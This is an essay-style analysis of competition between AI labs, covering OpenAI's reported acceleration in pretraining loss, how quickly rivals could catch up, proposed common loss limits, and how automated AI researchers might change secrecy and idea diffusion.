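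*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

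A lab four months behind OpenAI would have a loss about 0.007 higher at the old rate of improvement and 0.052 higher at the new rate. The larger gap is about two-thirds of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A rival could close it in four months if it learned to improve at the new rate, but would need more than two years at the old one. How quickly OpenAI's better pretraining methods spread therefore matters much more than it did in 2025.

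The steep fall may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, OpenAI was partly working through a backlog, and a rival without the same problems may have less to catch up on.

Loss also omits much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability do not show the sharp break seen in OpenAI's loss.

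A lab that is behind in pretraining can still make progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. The other half presumably depends on better pretraining.

The charts show that pretraining is producing gains again at OpenAI, much as o1's launch showed that reinforcement learning could, but a rival cannot learn from them how to lower its own loss. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. A lab that had been moving compute out of pretraining might reasonably move some back, and if several do, their research will become more alike before anyone outside OpenAI knows what OpenAI changed.

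Pachocki published the figures to support common limits on loss. A lab that reached a limit would wait there until it could understand and monitor its models better. Followers could catch up in the meantime, which would shorten the leader's lead in pretraining. But a waiting lab could use the time to find better training methods, an objection that Lorica draws from Anthropic's reply. Its lead in ideas would then grow even as followers matched its loss.

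### Researchers that cannot change employer

If AI models run most of a lab's experiments, fewer people will know what failed, so rivals will learn less through hiring and gossip. Secrets could then last longer, which in the earlier model of hoarded ideas lengthens the lead in months as well as in ideas. The labs have not reached that point. Anthropic estimates that people still led about three-quarters of its research in August, and the people who supervise Claude can move to rival labs.

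Labs also sell the public the AI models they use for research. A rival can pay to use a released Claude model in its own work, whereas Hanson's UberTool did not sell its tools. A leader can prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, as Anthropic had done with its August model for at least three months, but it then gives up the revenue. If it held models back for a few months and then sold them, rivals would be doing research with slightly outdated models.

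Even a stolen copy of the best automated AI researcher would not make two labs equal, because each needs chips to run it. A lab with ten times the compute could run ten times as many copies. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap between rich and poor labs even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

An engineer may remember a few dozen failed experiments, but AI agents that run experiments can leave a written record of thousands. One break-in could therefore reveal more than several departing researchers know.

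Labs may also find the same ideas without any leak if they use similar models to suggest what to try next. Models from different developers already make many of the same mistakes, and some labs may use the same rented model. If those models suggest the same experiments, rivals will often make the same discovery at about the same time. That would keep leads short, but every lab would also neglect the ideas that the models don't suggest.
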